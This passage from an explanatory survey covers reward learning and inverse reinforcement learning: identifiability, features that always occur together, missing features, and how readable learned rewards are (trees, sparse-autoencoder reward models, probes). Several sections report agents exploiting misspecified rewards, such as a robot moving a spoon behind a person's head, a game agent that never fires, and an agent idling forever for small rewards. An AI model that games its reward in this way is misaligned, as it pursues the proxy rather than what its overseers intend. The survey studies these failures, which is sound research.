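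Suppose a less patient driver has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. This driver also turns left 80 percent of the time if the reward is for the turn itself, but only 68 percent of the time if it is for the road. Observing both drivers therefore gives two equations for a and b.

Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two experts with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when the two environments share a shaping term. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) test the condition by placing the shaping terms of both environments side by side in a matrix with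 two columns per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix is one less than the number of columns.

On a grid with 100 cells, changing either the discount factor or the randomness of the moves was enough. Changing the discount factor would not be enough on a checkerboard where the agent must move to a square of the other color every turn, because the bonus for white squares would still fit both experts.

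No number of experts can identify the full reward if part of the state, like the weather, changes on its own. A person's driving doesn't affect whether it rains, so it can't reveal how much they enjoy sunshine. This ambiguity is often harmless. In a windy grid world, Rolland and colleagues found that four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for new patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

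Specifying the features in advance can make a reward identifiable, as Rolland and colleagues show with an example from finance. A firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its decisions. With an unrestricted reward, the matrix had a rank of 552, but identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, two experts determined all three weights exactly. This result depends on the assumption that those are the right three features.

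All of this assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where two environments pass the rank test but demonstrations are still nearly useless. One state has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the agent's actions barely affect which state comes next. The experts therefore act almost at random, and the true reward multiplied by −1 explains their behavior nearly as well as the true reward. In a new environment where actions do matter, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in return, where staying in the better state forever would give 10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different the environments are.

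### Two features that always occur together

Features that always occur together create an ambiguity that has nothing to do with shaping. Suppose a delivery robot learns from a courier who prefers paved streets. In the training town, every paved street has lights and no unpaved street does. Let p be 1 on paved streets and l be 1 on lit ones. If the demonstrations show that a paved, lit street is worth 1 and an unpaved, unlit one is worth 0, then every linear reward with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits:

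| Street | p (true reward) | l | ½p + ½l | p × l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved and lit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unpaved and unlit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paved and unlit (new town only) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unpaved and lit (new town only) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

These rewards are equal on every street in the training town, so neither a courier with a different discount factor nor new one-way rules would help distinguish them. All four would also score perfectly on held-out trips in the same town. But in a new town with lit gravel paths, a robot that learned the reward l would seek those paths out.

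A more flexible reward makes this problem much worse as the number of features grows. If m yes-or-no features always occur together, the training data contain only two of the 2ᵐ possible combinations. A linear reward with a constant term then leaves m − 1 weights undetermined, while an unrestricted reward leaves 2ᵐ − 2 values undetermined. For ten features, these counts are 9 and 1,022.

### High test accuracy and bad policies

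Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this can happen even when features don't coincide perfectly. They trained neural network rewards on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot trajectories, using the true reward to decide which was better. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

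| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

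The last two columns rule out poor policy training as the main explanation. On every task, the learned reward scores the worse policy higher.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy then reached speeds far outside the range in the data. In the feeding task, the error involved a relevant feature, the spoon's distance from the mouth. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of reducing that distance. This rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

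Tien and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Removing distractors greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature. Noise in the comparisons made the policies much worse, though test accuracy stayed high. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Making the reward network larger, and so more flexible, did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues compared the rewards learned by two networks with the true reward, using EPIC, a measure of the distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

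The scratching task needed a composite feature, because a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, moves far enough and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the necessary inputs, but it didn't learn to combine them even with more data or more capacity. Performance improved greatly when the researchers supplied a feature that indicated a successful scratch.

Two possible remedies did not work. Penalizing the policy for leaving the region covered by the training data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too. Performance also stayed poor after fifty rounds of new comparisons, each including trajectories from the latest policy.

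Tien and colleagues selected tasks on which the problem occurred, so their results show how serious it can be but not how common it is. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with enough comparisons. The problem also affects language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes reward models that respond to an answer's length or style, and proposes separating these from the factors that determine its quality.

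### Reasons attached to preferences

A comparison shows which trajectory a person prefers but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ. A trainable network represents each trajectory as a list of numbers φ, which ReCouPLe splits into a part along ψ and a remainder:

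φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, so it splits in the same way. Training makes the part along ψ predict the preference, and the strict version of the method penalizes any difference between the two trajectories in the remainder. Suppose the trajectories score 3 and 1 on the first part, and 2 and 0 on the remainder. The penalty is (2 − 0)² = 4, which pushes the two remainder scores toward each other.

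Nothing in this procedure alone prevents the network from encoding color along the "larger" direction. The training tasks discourage it. In simulated tasks with two cubes, the robot always had to handle the larger one. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, but the reason was the same in all of them. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors and tested whether each learned reward still preferred the trajectory with the larger cube. These are averages over the tasks, and guessing would give 50%:

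| Training | Robot state, 2 tasks | Robot state, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reasons as an additional training signal | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |

Separating the two parts helped most with images, where color is easy to pick up. With four tasks and direct access to the robot's state, it made little difference. Training on a variety of tasks also helped, even without any reasons. On the picking task with images, a reward trained on that task alone was right only 16.7% of the time after the swap, so it was mostly following color. Training on all four tasks raised this to 53.3%.

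People would not have to explain every choice. In the picking task with state inputs, ReCouPLe was right 82.0% of the time when every comparison came with a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did. A reward trained on that task without reasons was right 54.0% of the time. But a program generated the reasons and, in the cube tasks, always named the right feature. Real people may give vague or mistaken reasons, and Hwang and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation.

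### When a relevant feature is missing

Leaving out a relevant feature is the opposite mistake. Suppose the courier still cares only about paving, but the robot's feature list contains only lighting. In the training town, lighting is a perfect substitute for paving, so the demonstrations there can't reveal the omission.

Now suppose that one street in ten breaks the pattern. A linear reward based on lighting cannot explain why the courier avoids some lit streets and uses some dark ones. This misfit is a useful warning, and FERL uses a similar one to determine when to request a new feature from a person. A flexible reward that also receives each street's coordinates can memorize the exceptions, which removes the misfit and the warning. In a new town, the linear reward makes the same predictable mistake about lighting everywhere, while the flexible one may add arbitrary preferences for particular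 coordinates.

Tien and colleagues tested the effect of a missing feature in the feeding task by hiding the information about where the food went. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. (The 97.3% comes from a different experiment than the 60.3% in the table.) The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot could perform the task without the missing information but needed it to judge the result.

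This mistake was visible even on the training data, where the EPIC distance from the true reward rose from 0.165 to 0.684. With noisy comparisons, by contrast, the learned reward was closer to the true one on the training data but farther from it on the states the policy visited. Measuring either distance requires the true reward, which is available only in simulation.

### What the remedies can detect

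A transfer test can expose a wrong feature only if that feature and the right one do not always occur together in the new environment. The objectworld works well for this because its objects are placed at random. Testing in more towns would not expose the wrong feature if the same planning rule put lights on every paved street. The test also has to include training a new policy on the learned reward, since Tien and colleagues' rewards looked good until a policy optimized them. Outside simulation, a person has to judge the result.

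Demonstrations in varied environments can prevent the error, not just detect it. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. Villin and colleagues choose from a fixed set of environments, and their method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But the method assumes known features and a linear reward. If paving and lighting coincide in every available town, demonstrations from those towns cannot separate their effects. The guarantee for environments outside the set therefore includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

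Sparsity removes distractors that vary independently of the relevant features, as GPIRL did in the objectworld. It cannot distinguish features that always occur together. In the courier example, the sum of the absolute weights is 1 for p, for l and for every mixture in between. Penalizing the number of features instead would rule out the mixtures but leave p and l tied. Sparsity can also lead to the wrong reward if one distractor replaces two relevant features.

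Another approach is to keep every reward that fits. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish methods that pick any one of these rewards, methods that minimize the largest possible loss, and methods that minimize the average loss. Suppose the robot in the new town has three routes, and the true reward may be p, l or any mixture of the two:

| Route | Reward if only paving matters | Reward if only lighting matters | Average over all mixtures | Largest possible loss |
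|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved and unlit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unpaved and lit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paved and lit, with a detour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Picking any reward that fits the demonstrations could send the robot down the gravel path with no sign that the choice was uncertain. Minimizing the largest loss selects the detour, while minimizing the average loss selects one of the short routes, which are tied. Lazzati and Metelli favor averaging as a compromise. It is also simple to apply, because a policy's average value over a set of rewards equals its value under the average reward, so the agent has to solve only one planning problem.

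The robot can also use disagreement among the rewards in the set to decide when to ask a person about a feature. More demonstrators can shrink the set, as in Kim and colleagues' method, but the smaller set can still contain a useless constant reward. If the feature list includes lighting but not paving, every useful reward in the set favors the lit gravel path, so no disagreement prompts the robot to ask.

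## How readable learned rewards are

The demonstrations cannot show that a courier cares about paving rather than street lights, but a person who reads the learned reward might find a preference for street lights odd and ask about it. Whether a reward is readable, or interpretable, depends on what the reader wants to do:

- see which inputs affect the reward
- state the rule that turns those inputs into a number
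- predict what an agent with this reward will do

For the simulated driver who slows down near police, the reward's inputs are speed and distance to the police, and its rule is that high speeds are good except within a distance of 2. A reader can't tell from these how early the driver will brake. Attempts to change speed fail 30 percent of the time in Choi and Kim's simulator, so a careful driver brakes in advance, and how far in advance depends on the weights and the discount factor.

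In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) similarly distinguish explanations based on features and weights from those based on behavior. They warn that people who understand every feature and weight may still be unable to work out the best plan.

| Reward | Which inputs matter | What the rule is | What the agent will do |
|---|---|---|---|
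| Weighted sum of a few features | Visible in the weights, unless features occur together | Easy to state | Trade-offs are clear, but routes need a planner |
| Boosted trees (MMPBoost, LEARCH) | Visible in the splits | Hard to state once many trees add up | Planned paths on a cost map are easy to inspect |
| Conjunctions (FIRL, BNP-FIRL) and single decision trees | Visible in the formulas | Easy to state if there are few | Needs a planner |
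| Polynomials | Visible in the terms | Possible with 10 to 20 terms, but products of joint angles are hard to picture | Needs a simulator |
| Gaussian process | Visible in the relevance weights | Hidden | Needs a planner |
| Neural network | Needs further analysis | Hidden | Needs a trained policy |
| Features taught by people (FERL) | Named by the teacher | The weighted sum is clear, but each feature is a network | Needs a planner |
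| Program code (GRACE) | Visible in the variables | Easy to state if the code is short | Needs a trained policy |

### The objectworld reward, decoded

The four formulas that BNP-FIRL found in the objectworld fit on one line. Let f₁ and f₂ indicate closeness to colors 1 and 2 as before, and let f₃ be 1 if a color-3 object is less than 9 away. The learned reward is

R = 8.61 f₁f₂ − 11.53 f₁(1 − f₂) − 7.29 f₁(1 − f₂)f₃ + 0.51(1 − f₃).

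Adding up the terms that apply to each kind of cell gives six values:

| Cell | True reward | Learned, color 3 less than 9 away | Learned, color 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colors 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near color 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Not near color 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

A reader can easily see that two of the four formulas involve color 3, but can't tell that color 3 is a distractor without knowing what the expert wanted.

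The effect on behavior is harder to see because small rewards add up. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives 0.51 per step can collect a discounted total of up to 51 by staying away from color 3 forever. Suppose this agent cannot reach a cell near both colors, and its moves always succeed. It would then cross two cells near color 1 but not color 3, at −18.82 each, to get away from color 3. Under the true reward, it loses 2 on each of those cells and gains nothing.

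FIRL's 21 features are harder to take in as a whole, but the reward for a single cell can be easy to trace because each cell belongs to exactly one feature. In a balanced tree with 21 leaves, four or five yes-or-no questions lead to that reward, with no overlapping weights to add.

GPIRL's relevance weights would show directly whether color 3 matters, but not whether being near a color is good or bad, because the same weights fit a reward and its negative equally well. The rule relating colors to reward is spread across the kernel functions centered on all the inducing points.

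### Rewards as decision trees

Bewley and Lecue represent the whole reward as a single decision tree in which each split compares one variable with a threshold. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such trees as a middle option between linear models, which can express too little, and neural networks, which are too complex to read.

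The trees learn from preferences between trajectories. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the method into four stages:

1. Give each trajectory a score that explains the preferences.
2. Divide each score evenly over the trajectory's time steps, and set a leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall in it.
3. Keep adding the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.
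4. Remove splits that contribute too little.

Suppose two ten-step trajectories have scores of 10 and 0. Dividing each score evenly gives 1 per step for the first and 0 per step for the second. A leaf with six steps from the first and two from the second then gets a reward of 6/8 = 0.75. This method is simple, but it also rewards steps that didn't contribute to the trajectory's success.

This caused a failure in RoboCar, where a simulated car has to reach a goal in a random position. Bewley and Lecue trained the tree on preferences from 62 people. It rewarded closeness to the goal but also penalized leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, in some places, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most successful examples showed it driving straight ahead. In one late episode, the trained car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it, yet the learned reward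 ranked the episode in the top 10 percent. The tree made the cause easy to find, but Bewley and Lecue had already seen the failure when they used the tree to explain it.

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks, using 1,000 preferences generated from the true reward. The table shows the performance lost with each learned reward, as a fraction of the gap between an agent trained on the true reward and a random agent. Negative values mean the learned reward worked better than the true one.

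| Task | True reward | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | Linear | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase another jet | More terms and thresholds | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | Most terms and thresholds | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The tree did worst where the true reward was linear. This fits the earlier point that a tree needs many leaves to represent a sum of independent parts, though three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

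The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It learned the true reward's altitude limit of 50 but not its ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, since the lowest distance in any split was 43.3. It also used variables that the true reward does not contain, and one leaf's reward came from a single time step of an otherwise good trajectory. Even so, the agent trained on this tree slightly outperformed one trained on the true reward, so errors in a learned reward need not cause bad behavior in the training environment.

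### Trees trained by gradient descent

Splitting on one variable at a time is of little use for images, where one pixel means almost nothing. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use splits that weigh all the inputs together. A split sends input x to the left with probability

p(x) = σ( β(w · x + b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

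The weights w and b are learned by gradient descent, and β controls how sharp the split is. (For Atari games, each split also contains a small image-processing layer.)

The tree's soft output is the average reward of all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, while its hard output is the reward of the most probable leaf. If one split leads to rewards of 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the soft output is 0.6 and the hard output is 1. The hard output is easier to trace, but it doesn't increase when an agent raises the probability of the leaf with reward 1 from 0.6 to 0.9.

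| Task and measure | Neural network | Tree, soft | Tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (out of 200) | 156.3 | 190.9 | 200.0 |
| CartPole, start at the edge of the track | 20.7 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0 to 3 (% of best return) | 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0 to 9 (% of best return) | 97.7 | 97.3 | 92.9 |
| Breakout (average of the middle half of results) | 48.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
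| Beam Rider (average of the middle half of results) | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

The digit and Atari rows show the better of the tree versions that Kalra and Brown tried.

In CartPole, the preferences depended on keeping the pole upright and the cart on the track. But the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the training data contained little evidence about the cart's position. The tree's three splits depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. Largely ignoring the cart's position did no harm when the cart started in its usual place. When it started at the edge of the track, agents trained on the tree's or the network's reward failed, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172.0.

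The tree for the space shooter Beam Rider mistakenly gave a reward of 0 to screens with the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because a similar flash appears when the player loses a life. The trained agents moved to one side of the screen, avoided being hit and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown could find the problem in the tree before training any agent.

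This is good evidence that a readable reward can reveal an error in advance. But the people who found the error had built the method and knew how the game awards points. Even they had trouble interpreting the larger, 16-leaf tree for ten digits.

### Inspecting a network reward

Saliency methods measure how strongly a network's output responds to each input in a given state. The small network that represents the objectworld reward, −2f₁ + 3 max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 1), shows their main limitation. On empty ground the hidden unit is off and the slopes are −2 for f₁ and 0 for f₂, so color 1 looks bad and color 2 looks irrelevant. Near both colors the unit is on and the slopes are 1 and 3, so both colors look good. Each result is correct for its own state, but neither shows the full rule, which is that the reward is 1 near both colors, −2 near color 1 alone, and 0 elsewhere.

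Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency to look for failures in learned rewards. They found that these rewards often rely on incidental aspects of the environment, and that existing methods often highlight irrelevant changes in the reward.

Shaping is one source of irrelevant changes. Suppose an agent walks along cells 1, 2 and 3 to a goal, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 3, −2 and 5 for the three cells and 0 for the goal. Adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the rewards for the three moves to −4.8, 6.5 and −4, which makes it look as if the agent should avoid the goal. Subtracting the term recovers 0, 0 and 1.

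In practice nobody knows Φ, so an algorithm has to search for the shaping that makes the reward simplest, for example the one that leaves the fewest non-zero values. Bewley and colleagues mention Jenner and Gleave's 2022 work on such simplifying transformations. The simplified reward is easier to read, but it may still be complicated if the underlying reward is.

Another approach compares a trajectory with an altered version that receives a different reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) found that such pairs are informative but not enough to understand the reward perfectly. It left testing with people to future work.

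### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model usually computes its score from thousands of hidden numbers with no obvious meaning. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, replace these numbers with features that people can label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each hidden state using a few features from a very large set. Their system, SARM, computes

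z = TopK( W(x − b) ) and reward = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where x is the hidden state at the end of the response, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, SARM has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. GPT-4o then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it.

One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations, programming and other technical content. A reader can tell that technical writing raises the score, but not whether the calculations have to be correct. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weights of safety-related features, which shifted the scores of the intended examples with little effect on others. The reward can therefore be edited by changing its weights, though this result doesn't show how a language model trained on the edited reward would behave.

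SARM is a weighted sum, and Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms conventional reward models. But fully explaining one score may involve 192 terms. The layers that produce x also keep changing during reward training, so a feature can come to respond to different text than it did when the autoencoder learned it.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) start from a concept they can name, which is whether a language model has properly corrected or retracted a false claim. They estimate this with probes, small networks trained to detect a concept from the model's hidden states. They argue that these simple probes can represent fewer wrong solutions than a full reward model. The complete system, including monitoring and corrections during writing, reduced false claims by 58%. Changes in the trained model's ordinary writing accounted for 10 of those 58 points.

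A concept's name does not reveal how a probe recognizes it. Attention maps showed that the probes focused on names and relations in successful corrections, but more on punctuation in a failed one. Prasad and colleagues therefore also checked the resulting behavior. A model could reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall, but theirs made almost as many after training (63.4 per answer) as before (63.6).

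### The case for linear rewards over rich features

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* keeps the reward linear, partly because linear rewards are easier to interpret, and puts any non-linearity into the features. Suppose the reward for a trip subtracts 1 point per minute and 2 points per dollar. Spending a dollar is then worthwhile if it saves more than two minutes, whatever the route. A reader can check this exchange rate without understanding how the planner works.

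Linearity also makes the weights easier to learn. Each answer to a preference question rules out part of the region of possible weights, and the framework chooses questions that roughly halve what remains. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R the size of the initial region and ε the permitted error. For n = 5, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 31, before a constant factor. The framework was presented without experiments, so it is unknown how well it handles inconsistent answers.

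*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind to study polite speech. A speaker commenting on a friend's bad cake weighs conveying the truth, making the friend feel good, and appearing to care about both. The three weights make it easy to compare people with language models. The weight on appearing to care about both was 0.62 for people asked to be informative and 0.44 for people asked to be kind.

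But the feature for appearances is itself complicated. It depends on what a listener would infer about the speaker's priorities, which depends on how the listener thinks speakers choose their words. The weighted sum is simple because the features contain most of the complexity.

The main objection to the linear approach is that a weighted sum of complex features can still be hard to read. A neural network with a linear last layer is also such a sum, but that doesn't make it readable. Interactions between features also mean that a single weight no longer gives a fixed exchange rate. In −2f₁ + 3f₁f₂, the weight on color 1 is negative, although being near color 1 is good whenever color 2 is near too. A small tree expresses such a condition more directly. A linear reward is easiest to read when it has a few features that people understand separately, such as minutes and dollars.

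### What readability costs

Making rewards readable reduces performance more on some tasks than on others. BNP-FIRL's formulas did no worse than a Gaussian process in the objectworld, and trees performed close to networks on the aircraft tasks. But on Atari the trees did much worse, especially with the hard output.

Some of the loss in performance comes from training the agent rather than from representing the preferences. On two of the three aircraft tasks, trees predicted the direction of preferences better than networks did but still produced worse agents. A tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so an agent may get no signal that it is making progress. Kalra and Brown suspect a similar problem with their hard outputs. Training on the soft output helps, but then the agent maximizes a slightly different reward from the one people read.

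Reward code can also lack a signal of progress, as in the two-door task of Sapora and colleagues. Adding rewards for progress helps, but it can introduce mistakes that a reader could miss even after understanding every line. The short program from their grid world gives 100 when the object is directly in front of the agent and 1/(1 + d) otherwise, so an agent that stands beside the object without facing it collects 0.5 per step. If the episode ends on success and has no time limit, standing there forever gives a discounted total of 50 with γ = 0.99, so the agent prefers to turn and collect 100. With γ = 0.999, the total is 500, so the agent never finishes the task.

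Longer programs are also harder to check. When Sapora and colleagues evolved one reward for many tasks, the language model built up a library of helper functions and reused them. This shortens the main program, but a reader verifying it also has to check the helpers.

### Whether people find the errors

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of how well someone understands a reward: describing it freely, picking its features from a list and weighting them, choosing the better of several trajectories, and demonstrating the best one. The score for each of the first two is the number of correct items divided by the number of distinct items in the person's answer and the true answer combined.

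Suppose a delivery robot cares about paving and distance, and more about paving. A person says it cares about paving and lighting, and more about paving. Together, the two answers contain three features and two comparisons. They share only one of these five items, paving, so the score is 0.2. In a town where every paved street is lit, the same person could still always pick the better of two equally long routes, so testing only predictions would miss the misunderstanding. Sanneman and Shah described an experiment with these tests but had not yet run it.

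*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested how well people understood agents' preferences in two studies. It compared three kinds of explanation: showing what would have happened after a different action, splitting the expected reward into its components, and combining the two. Finding a mistake in an agent's preferences requires understanding them, but it is a different task.

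Almost all the evidence that the rewards described here are readable comes from the people who designed them. Choi and Kim judged their own formulas to be easy to interpret, and the 62 people in Bewley and Lecue's study supplied preferences but were not asked to read the tree. Kalra and Brown found real errors, but an outside reader would not have known where to look for them. A more convincing test would plant an error in a reward, show people the reward as a tree, a program or a network with saliency maps, and measure how often they find the error before an agent is trained.
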